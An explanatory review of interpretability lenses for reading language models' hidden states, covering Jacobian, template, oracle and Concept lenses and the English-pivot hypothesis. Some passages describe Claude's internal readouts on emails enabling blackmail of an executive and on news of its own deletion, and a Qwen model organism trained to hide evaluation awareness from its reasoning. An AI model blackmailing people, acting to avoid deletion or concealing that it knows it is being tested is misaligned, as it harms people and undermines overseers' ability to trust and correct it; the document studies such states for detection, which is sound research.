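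The answer to one two-step prompt is "red", and the intermediate concept is "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered from 0 to 100), with "Mars" lower in the list, if at all. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

This scoring rewards a lens for finding the right word at some layer and doesn't penalize the wrong words around it. Nanda expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur.

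Gurnee and colleagues then ablated concepts by removing the state's component along the concept's lens vector. On two-step questions, ablating with Jacobian lens vectors changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating with vectors from the other lenses. Part of this advantage follows from how Jacobian lens vectors are defined. Each is the average direction in which a token's score is most sensitive, so removing it should affect the output.

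Swapping is a stricter test. If a state contains 3 times the vector for "Mars" and 0.5 times the vector for "Earth", the swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The swap counts as a success only if the model's top answer becomes the right one for Earth. In all three sizes of Claude, swaps with Jacobian lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses' vectors.

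A swap could succeed even if the model isn't looking anything up. Nanda considers the possibility that "France" and "Paris" have overlapping vectors, so that swapping the country changes the capital directly. But in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked significantly better than swapping the answer, which we wouldn't expect if this were the explanation.

### Where the tuned lens wins

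The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training objective. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor score an advantage, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best showed the steps leading to it.

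In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input, and had little to do with the state. The two lenses' vectors for individual tokens had a cosine of about 0.9, so A had almost no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the two lenses gave nearly identical predictions.

This strengthens the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B came from the tuned lens rather than the model. The check isn't conclusive because it was done on Claude rather than Pythia, but removing b from the Pythia lens would be a simple test.

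### Choices that matter little, at least on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues varied how they fitted the Jacobian lens. It outperformed both alternatives with only 10 prompts, and using up to 1,000 improved it modestly. Recovery improved slightly, and noise sometimes fell, when they took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states instead of the last layer's. Medians gave similar results to means. Neither leaving out the opening tokens of each sequence nor restricting the kind of text made a meaningful difference, though the effect of the fitting corpus's language needs to be tested separately.

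They also describe the results as fairly consistent across target positions. Nanda reads the same results differently, attributing most of the improvement to the inclusion of later positions, because a version restricted to the effect on the current position was only mildly better than the logit lens. That makes sense for a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport, since "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but may well come up a few words later.

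### The failure on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by the median rank, over 60 prompts, that each gave the token the model itself predicted next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small, and did better at only 1 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, by a single rank. In GPT-2 small's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked this token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd.

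This result doesn't refute the Jacobian lens, because next-token prediction is the one test on which it was also outperformed on Claude. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts. The logit lens also already works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct.

The replication also scored tokens one to five places ahead at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a fairer test of the Jacobian lens because averaging over later positions should help there. The lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, giving those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from 5.0 nats at one place ahead to 7.3 at five. The test covers only words that appear in the text, not unspoken steps towards an answer, but the result is evidence against treating the lens as a general forecast of what a model will say.

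Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the outcome. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better everywhere. On Claude, leaving out opening tokens had made no meaningful difference, so the claim that "the recipe doesn't matter much" may not hold for every model.

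One attempted repair, keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, put the Jacobian lens ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and they were generic filler such as commas and spaces. Because common tokens are often the right prediction, a lens can do well on this measure by ranking them first regardless of the prompt.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the resources needed to run the method, also found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction on GPT-2 medium. It traces the problem to a few directions that the lens's matrix, J, amplifies about ten times as much as the rest, which favours punctuation and grammatical words. It suggests replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. This change improved agreement with the model at all layers,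 and at layer 12 the modified lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

Most of that recovery is less impressive than it looks, because (J + λI)h = Jh + λh, so a large λ turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. Only a score above the logit lens's, as at layer 12, is evidence that J adds something. Parts of the analysis also used samples as small as 32.

### Mixed success on Qwen

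Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. They had to write new test questions for the model, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on Claude. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated. Scores for unnamed concepts looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones.

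The results on two-step questions were less convincing. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, as expected if "France" and "Paris" have overlapping vectors. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy to rule out this overlap. The results on couplets and arithmetic failed to replicate, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker than Claude.

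A much smaller model gave a more uniform result. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, fits the lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop, and scores it on Anthropic's own six prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Arithmetic | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
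| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Couplets | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Both lenses score close to zero on the last two sets, so the Jacobian lens has a useful lead on four sets. The test involved no interventions. Still, that lead on a model of this size makes it less likely that the lens failed on GPT-2 just because GPT-2 is small. Running these prompt sets on GPT-2 would help show whether the model or the measure caused the failure.

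### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens fails to read. *R-lens*, published in August 2026, offers evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the lens. Its method keeps the averaging and the unembedding but changes the backward pass that computes the derivatives. It treats some quantities, such as the divisor in the normalization, as constants so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers.

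When a model is asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens shows it from layer 14. "Basketball" appears at the word "Jordan" in layer 4 instead of layer 20. The modified lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

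"Japan" at layer 2 might reflect only a stored association with the word "sushi". To test whether the model used the directions behind such readouts, *R-lens* ablated the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, ablating with the modified lens's vectors lowered accuracy much more than ablating with the Jacobian or logit lens's vectors. When the ablation covered only the first half of the layers, the result held for all but two of the smaller models. A noisy early-layer Jacobian readout is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains nothing a word could name.

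## What happens when concepts and tokens do not match one to one?

"Mars" and "Japan" are convenient test cases because each is a single token. The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so a single entry can name a concept only if the concept's name is one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two examples from Claude of concepts whose names span several tokens. When the model read emails that gave it the means to blackmail an executive, the lens's top entries were "black" and "ext", the second presumably the start of "extort". On a question that required working out "photosynthesis", the closest entry was "phot".

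A reader who already suspects blackmail will recognize "black" in a readout as part of that word, but anyone else might take it for the colour or the start of "black hole". A phrase such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Many tokenizers also split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of 22 has no token of its own.

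### How much the lens loses on longer words

Gurnee and colleagues tested how concept length affects recovery, using 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top ten entries. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens didn't help. One weakness of averaging is that it ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same score.

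Swaps also worked much less often on concepts that take more than one token, in a test with 53 single-token pairs and 59 multi-token pairs. For example, when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answers "Russian". Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky's and Beethoven's names, did not change the answer to "German".

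A failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. Most of the failures in Gurnee and colleagues' main experiments involved concepts whose lens vectors were barely active before the swap. The researchers expect that some of these concepts were present in a form that no single token's vector matches.

### Does the model itself have the whole word?

Earlier research suggests that the model has more than "black" at that point, although the lens may be right and the model may add the rest only when it writes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites studies of "token erasure" and of models' "inner lexicons" that found word-level structure spanning several tokens.

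Gong and colleagues tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in five open models. They fed each word to the models in two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". Each prompt contained an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. They collected the hidden states from the sentence about Paris, subtracted the average state at each position, and combined the results into one vector. Only the word changed between prompts, so what remained should reflect the word.

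They then compared this vector with the Jacobian lens vectors of all 500 words. The closest one belonged to the original, unsplit word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Using the vector for the first piece instead gave the right word at most 58.2% of the time, and averaging the vectors for the two pieces gave it at most 66.8%.

So the models had assembled the word and carried it into a sentence about something else. The match was good enough to pick one word out of 500, but not exact. In a related check on three of the models, the median cosine between the assembled vector and the word's own direction was between 0.34 and 0.46. These are also common words that the models normally process as single tokens. A word that the tokenizer always splits may not have an equally clean direction.

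### The template lens

The Jacobian lens is difficult to extend to "blackmail", which is split into the tokens "black" and "mail". The lens measures how a small change inside the model affects a token's score, but the model scores "mail" only after it has written "black". Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call the template lens, which uses averages instead of derivatives.

They made a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages on varied topics that ended just before the word would naturally come. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position, which gave a mean state μ_w for each word w. They then computed

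t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. A word's score is the dot product of t_w with the state.

Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, called whitening, reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. Suppose a state has two independent numbers with variances 4 and 0.25. Before "blackmail", the first is typically 1 above its mean and the second 0.5 above. Dividing each shift by its variance gives (0.25, 2). The second number now dominates because its shift is larger relative to how much it usually varies.

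The template lens doesn't use the unembedding matrix to score words, so researchers can choose which words can appear instead of being limited to the tokenizer's vocabulary. If hidden states were normally distributed, the template lens would also approximate a Jacobian lens for whole words, by the same result that links the average Jacobian to regression. They aren't, so in practice it is partly a correlational method like the tuned lens.

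It put "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" at or near the top of the list, and its success stayed roughly constant as concepts got longer. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed "Russian" to "German", and the reverse replacement worked too. The two lenses were about equally good on single-token concepts, with each slightly ahead on some tests.

The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers it sometimes skips to the answer. At the last layer, where predicting the next word should be easy, when the word the model wrote next was on the lens's list, it ranked in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words ranked high on many unrelated transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues deleted these from the list, which they admit is not a principled solution. A word that isn't on the list can't appear, and adding one requires a few hundred runs of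 the model.

### The oracle lens

Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so the oracle lens uses an extra model, the oracle, to propose them. Gong and colleagues first train another model, the reconstructor, to predict the template vector any phrase would have. They then build a dictionary of phrase vectors, break hidden states down into combinations of those vectors, and use the results to train the oracle to produce a list of phrases from a hidden state. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the oracle for phrases whose vectors, combined using nonnegative weights, reconstruct as much of the state as possible.

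On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in the whitened states on average. For the blackmail emails, the phrases read out at an unremarkable word in a sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which are far easier to interpret than "black" alone.

At most positions the phrases look like predictions of the next few words, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model generated text from that point, it produced only ordinary continuations such as "2 hours ago". Gurnee and colleagues think the difference between positions comes from the states, since the oracle was rewarded only for reconstruction at every kind of position.

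However, the reward probably constrains a phrase's meaning better than its wording, because two phrases with nearly the same vector earn nearly the same reward. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the state relates to deletion than that it is in the first person. This problem is more serious for methods that generate free text.

### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues wanted whole concepts without a fixed list or extra trained models. Their method, Concept Lens, guesses candidates and then scores them.

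One test prompt asks Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens takes possible first tokens, such as "black", from the Jacobian lens's top 100 entries. It shows each one to the model with the original prompt and lets the model complete it to at most four tokens. It keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.

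To score a candidate, it first derives a vector v the same way as in the "airport" test, from states in the sentence about Paris. If those states come from a different layer than the state h being read, a further step finds the vector at h's layer with the most similar effect on the final layer. The score is

score of candidate = m × unit(norm(J v)) · norm(J h),

where "unit" scales a vector to length one and m is the median length of the readout rows. The tokens in the vocabulary get scores from the same formula, with each readout row scaled to length one in place of the candidate's vector. "Black hole" therefore competes directly with every token, and it came first. This is a form of cosine scoring, so it discards the row lengths that the model itself uses.

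The main test used 2,400 prompts of this kind on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Every intermediate concept took two to four tokens in all five tokenizers. A concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any layer within a preset range. On average across the models, Concept Lens found 36.6% of concepts when built on the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when built on R-lens. A template lens with 38,400 entries found 21.7%.

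Most of this gap arises because the template lens's list contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. When Gong and colleagues added the target to each method's candidates, the averages were 89.0%, 89.9% and 74.0%. The comparison still favored Concept Lens, because a template had to outrank tens of thousands of other templates, whereas a Concept Lens candidate had to outrank at most a few dozen others besides the tokens. Concept Lens is clearly better at including the right concept in its list, but it is less certain that it also scores concepts better.

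It is also much cheaper to set up. Gong and colleagues give these figures for Qwen3.6-27B, not counting the cost of fitting the Jacobian lens:

| Method | Layers covered | Preparation, in hours on one A100 processor | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | 4.4 seconds |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30, plus $1,500–2,000 to generate passages | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | 5.1 seconds |

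### How much does Concept Lens read from the state?

The model sees the original prompt when it completes the first token, so it could work out "black hole" from the description of trapped light without using the hidden state. To see how much the lens contributes, Gong and colleagues had the model propose concepts from the prompt alone. Without the lens's clues, the R-lens version found 47.2% of concepts on average, compared with 54.5% with them. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, leaving out the clues improved the result from 40.3% to 52.8%.

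Although the candidates come largely from the prompt, their scores depend on the state. Gong and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of two different concepts. When they kept the candidates fixed but replaced the state with the one from the paired prompt, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 68.9% to 3.6% on Qwen3.6-27B, and to about 10% or less on every model.

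Yet reading the internal state may add little on a large model. Gong and colleagues also ranked candidates without a lens, by the likelihood the model assigned to each one as a continuation. On Llama-3.1-8B, this ranking put the target in the top ten 70.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the Concept Lens score. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 88.1% and 90.0%, even though the Concept Lens score was taken from its best layer.

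Concepts that share a first token are a harder test, since a lens that shows only that token, such as "black", can't tell them apart. Among 37 such pairs, Concept Lens ranked the right concept higher for both prompts in 26 pairs on Qwen3.6-27B and 25 on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt's wording also matters. On Qwen3-14B, the version of Concept Lens built on the Jacobian lens found 31.5% of concepts in the main test, but 0.3% to 4.2% on a subset of the questions that Gong and colleagues rephrased in three ways. They suggest that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept with those wordings.

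Interventions give some evidence that the vectors affect the model's output. Gong and colleagues removed one concept's vector from the state and added its partner's. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it. Swaps were clean in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the underlying lens, compared with at most 1.6% for random directions.

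Templates reached only 1.4% to 9.8%, which is surprising given how well they worked on Claude. The two tests used different models, passages and ways of intervening, so we can't tell whether templates are unreliable or just sensitive to how researchers build and use them.

A direct comparison with the oracle lens is largely inconclusive. At the one layer of Qwen3.6-27B where both methods work, Concept Lens found 1.1% of concepts with the Jacobian lens and 2.8% with R-lens, while the oracle lens's output mentioned 2.2%. This layer comes just before the ones where first tokens usually become readable.

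### Chinese phrases in Qwen's vocabulary

Some vocabularies have a single token for a phrase a researcher needs. Qwen's has many Chinese tokens, and a few of them translate to a whole question in English. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found these while replicating the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". The unexpected line break suggests verse, although the words alone could be ordinary prose.

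They found four such tokens: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). These tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short sentences with no clear context, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the tokens mostly disappeared and the genre showed up earlier.

If the vocabulary had only English tokens, the lens could at best have shown separate words such as "what" and "mean", which are common enough to overlook. The three researchers suspect that other models have similar states that a single-token lens can't show. If they are right, Qwen is a natural experiment in what a vocabulary hides, but the experiment is incomplete because they haven't yet looked for the same thing in a model without these tokens. They could do so with a template for "what does it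 mean".

To test whether the model uses these directions, they wrote ambiguous prompts that the model can continue correctly only if it recognizes the context. They then subtracted the tokens' vectors from the states. The model became worse at recognizing the context, and the drop was greater with these tokens' vectors than with others. Nanda calls the results preliminary. Subtracting vectors can simply damage a model, and the tokens might be a sign of confusion or a by-product of resolving it, rather than part of how the model does so.

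Another possible explanation is that the lens is partly showing a natural continuation of the text in Chinese. 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") normally comes right after the expression being asked about, whereas the English question starts with "what does", so the Chinese phrase can naturally follow a short, puzzling line of text. The steering result is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, but only if the steering didn't just damage the model.

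### One concept, many tokens

It is just as common for one concept to have several tokens. Most tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so "test" with a space before it and "test" without one are different tokens with different readout rows. "Test" and "TEST" may be two more, and synonyms such as "exam" add others.

Suppose a lens gives 4% to "test" with a leading space, 3% to "test" without one, 3% to "Test" and 6% to "chat". The top entry is "chat", although the three forms of "test" total 10%. Ranking individual tokens therefore favours concepts with few written forms. Adding up the forms fixes this, but someone has to choose which tokens to include, and each added token can only raise the total. The total is therefore meaningful only when compared with the total for another set, or for the same set on other prompts.

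The same choice affects interventions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, and found that it became more honest even when it wasn't asked to reflect. To test whether ethics-related concepts in the hidden states caused the improvement, they ablated the lens vectors of 176 tokens that had become more active and were on a list of words about ethics and reflection. On a test of whether the model would admit to a made-up software bug, training had lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and the ablation raised it to 0.22.

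On a second test, ablating a set of 63 tokens reversed less of the gain. Training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the ablation raised it only to 0.23. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect depends on concepts missing from their list or on changes the lens doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these, so a partial result may reflect an incomplete explanation or just an incomplete word list.

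Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how much the readout can matter. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the sign § in its answer whenever it identified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then used the Jacobian lens, fitted on the original model, to predict from earlier hidden states whether the sign would appear. They scored each state by the log of the total probability the lens gave to a set of evaluation-related tokens. Some versions subtracted the same quantity for a set of control or deployment-related tokens.

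They tried 22 such readouts. The table compares the one they label "Anthropic" with the best one, an "extended lexicon difference" that subtracts deployment words from evaluation words. Both use the state just before the model starts reasoning. Each number is the probability that a prompt that led to the sign scores higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Prompts | Anthropic readout | Extended lexicon difference |
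|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same states and the same lens. With the first readout, the lens scores close to chance and below the best linear probe, which had a median of 0.661. With the second readout, the lens scores above the probe. A researcher who tried only one readout could have concluded that either method works better, depending on which readout they chose.

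The word list may not account for the whole difference, because the two readouts may differ in what they subtract. Donnelly and colleagues also picked the best of 22 readouts using the same data they report, so part of the best readout's lead could be luck. Choosing the token set on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half would show how much of that lead is real. The BBH result is especially hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign almost perfectly (0.973). Without BBH, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657, still a sizeable gap. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable, and on the Triggers prompts even the best lens readout was no better than chance.

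## What is the evidence that multilingual models work in English inside?

The choice of which tokens to count also matters for the best-known conclusion researchers have drawn from lenses, that multilingual models work in English. The English pivot hypothesis holds that a model processes other languages through English or English-like internal states. This would help explain why models trained mostly on English do so well in languages that make up far less of their training data. It would also be a reason to worry that English habits of expression affect a model's answers in every language.

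### "Flower" before 花

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on Meta's Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used three kinds of prompt and applied the logit lens at the last position of each. A translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stops where its translation should begin. A repetition prompt has the same layout, but the model only has to copy a Chinese word. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples, then describes something, such as a common gift that grows in gardens, and leaves out the word for it.

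The Chinese tests use words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. 花 and "flower", for example, each have a readout row, so the lens can compare them directly. This rules out the simplest artefact, in which English leads because the vocabulary has no token for the Chinese word.

On translation and cloze prompts, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then declined as the Chinese word's probability slowly grew and overtook it in the last few layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 followed this pattern, and the results for German, French and Russian were similar.

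Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the largest model into three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the probabilities are spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, they concentrate on a few tokens, and English is the most probable language. In layers 71 to 80, Chinese is the most probable. They also measured how close the states lie to the readout rows as a whole, relative to how close the rows lie to each other. This figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and reached 30% only in the third phase. So while English was the most probable language, much of the state pointed in directions that hardly affect any token's score.

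For this reason they don't conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and back. On their account, the middle layers work with concepts, and the readout rows for English tokens lie closer to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. They describe the model's internal lingua franca as "not English but concepts", with a bias towards English.

Suppose the first number in a state stands for the concept of a flower and the second for the output language, with negative values for English and positive ones for Chinese. The row for "flower" is (1.0, −1.0) and the row for 花 is (0.8, 1.0). A middle-layer state of (3, 0) has no language component, but it scores "flower" at 3.0 and 花 at 2.4. When the late layers change the state to (3, 1), the scores become 2.0 and 3.4. The readout goes from English to Chinese even though the model never selected an English word. A model that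 did select the English word first could produce the same readouts.

English tokens may also lead partly because they have an advantage in every state. The lengths of Llama-2's readout rows have a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean, and in the earlier toy example a 9% difference in length was enough to put "big" ahead of 大. When Wendler and colleagues mapped states and answers in two dimensions, the English answers clustered together, which suggests that a state favouring one English word tends to favour others too. A general advantage could explain why the right English word beats its Chinese counterpart, but not why it ranks above other English words. Measuring how much the English words for unrelated concepts rise at the same layers would help separate this general advantage from an effect specific to the right word.

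### Does it depend on having single tokens?

On repetition prompts, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or even faster, while for German, French and Russian, English still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for its words.

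Their own test of Estonian doesn't fit this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on repetition prompts Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. They ran it only on the smallest Llama-2, but the result suggests that something besides the number of single-token words determines how soon a language appears.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because a tuned lens trained to match the final Chinese answer could turn an English-like state into a Chinese readout, hiding the signs of English that the experiment was meant to detect.

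### Models trained on less English

If the English lead comes from the training data, it should shrink in models trained on more of another language. Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2 with two Japanese-centred models in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (2025). Swallow is a version of Llama-2 further trained on mostly Japanese text, while LLM-jp-3 was trained on a balanced mix from the start. The table shows their results on Japanese cloze prompts.

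| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Language of middle-layer readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | Mostly Japanese |

A model trained on almost as much English as Japanese can give mainly Japanese readouts on Japanese prompts, which is good evidence against the idea that all multilingual models pivot through English.

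Japanese also appeared when neither the source nor the target was Japanese. In one example, the models had to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备). In the middle layers, Llama-2 ranked "prepar" first, LLM-jp-3 ranked the Japanese 準備 first, and Swallow's readout included both. In general, earlier layers favoured whichever of English and Japanese was closer to the source language, and later layers favoured whichever was closer to the target.

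Zhong and colleagues count the token 準備 as Japanese, but it is also the traditional Chinese form of 准备, so the language can't be identified from the token alone. Japanese is more likely in a model trained mainly on Japanese and English.

The same ambiguity affects the results for Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced range of languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1 8B and with Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. For translation from English into Chinese, Llama's readouts were mostly English until the final layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2's were Chinese through most layers. Aya's were more mixed, with several languages, including Japanese, appearing in layers 20 to 27, although English remained the highest.

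English was the source language in that example, so part of its lead may come from the English word in the prompt. Trinley and colleagues suggest that the Japanese appears because Aya draws on related languages. But "cloud" is 云 in simplified Chinese and 雲 in both Japanese and traditional Chinese, and Aya was trained on both forms of Chinese. Some of the apparent Japanese could be the right answer in traditional Chinese.

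Chinese-LLaMA-2 also has about 20,000 more tokens in its vocabulary than Llama 2. Its readouts may be more Chinese because the model changed, because the set of tokens that can appear in them changed, or both. Giving a model the same Chinese training without the new tokens would separate these explanations.

The contrast seems even sharper in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found in *LINGUAMAP* that English stayed below 10% in BLOOM-7.1B's readouts, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese reached 40% to 100% in the first ten layers when the model was working in those languages. In Qwen-3-32B, English led until about layer 55.

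The early-layer part of this contrast may be an artifact of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found that, with BLOOM, the lens often just returns the input token. When BLOOM is writing Arabic, each input token is the Arabic token it has just written, so a lens that returns it would make the early layers look Arabic whatever the model was computing.

An English lead also appears in newer models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports an English default in the intermediate layers of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, though its main evidence comes from activation patching rather than a lens.

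### How do researchers decide which language a token belongs to?

A lens returns tokens without language labels. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Each study therefore needs a rule for inferring languages from a list of tokens, and every rule has its own errors.

Wendler and colleagues know the right answer in each language, so they add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. Without this step, a word that the tokenizer splits would seem to have almost no probability. But the totals can include probability that belongs to other words. The token "f" also begins "forest" and "fire", and the total for 花 includes both the character's own token and the first byte of its encoding, which about 4,000 other characters share.

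Trinley and colleagues add up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and apply a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. The threshold also removes weak but real signals, so a language that reached 0.09 on every prompt would look the same as one that never appeared.

Researchers can't use known answers to identify the language of wrong or unexpected words, so some use an automatic language detector. Tamo and colleagues take the top token at each position, join the tokens into words, and run a detector that compares each word's characters with statistical profiles of languages. This avoids labelling fragments one by one. But a single word provides little evidence of its language, and the detector can't distinguish two languages by a word they share.

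Shared words can also mislead researchers who know the answers. Zhong and colleagues found that Lucie, a model trained on similar amounts of French and English, sometimes gave English answers a higher probability on French prompts. They suspect that some English words on their list are also French words with similar meanings, which would make a French readout look English.

Script easily distinguishes English from Arabic, but not Chinese from Japanese, which share many characters. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, ran into this problem after training a Japanese-adapted Qwen model to write out its reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai therefore reports only English versus non-English tokens, and advises researchers to state this uncertainty explicitly. Many of the non-English tokens in the comparison models' readouts looked Chinese, so counting every Chinese character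 as Japanese would have changed the results substantially.

On science questions in English, the training raised the share of reasoning written in Japanese from 0% to 100%. On this coarse measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the preference for non-English tokens at the start of the reasoning rose by 0.435 in the last six layers but fell by 0.098 in the middle layers. So a model can switch entirely to writing its reasoning in another language without a matching change in its middle-layer readouts.

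To tell apart closely related languages in the same script, Qian and Scherrer count letters that only one of the languages uses, such as æ and ø for Norwegian and ä and ö for Swedish. This is more reliable than a language detector on short text, but words without these letters count for neither language.

Rare scripts have a more basic problem, since the tokenizer may split their characters into separate bytes. Every character in Devanagari, Telugu, Malayalam and Thai begins with the same byte, so if that byte is the top token, the readout hasn't identified the script, language or word. Tokenizers seldom split English words this way. If researchers discard tokens that they can't assign to a language, they will discard more from these languages than from English, which will raise the English share of the remaining tokens.

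### Latin letters for words in other scripts

Some readouts in Latin letters are not English. *RomanLens* (2025) introduced a way to count what it calls latent romanization, in which pieces of a word appear in Latin letters before the model writes the word in its native script. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in transliteration, where a model rewrites a word in another script without translating it.

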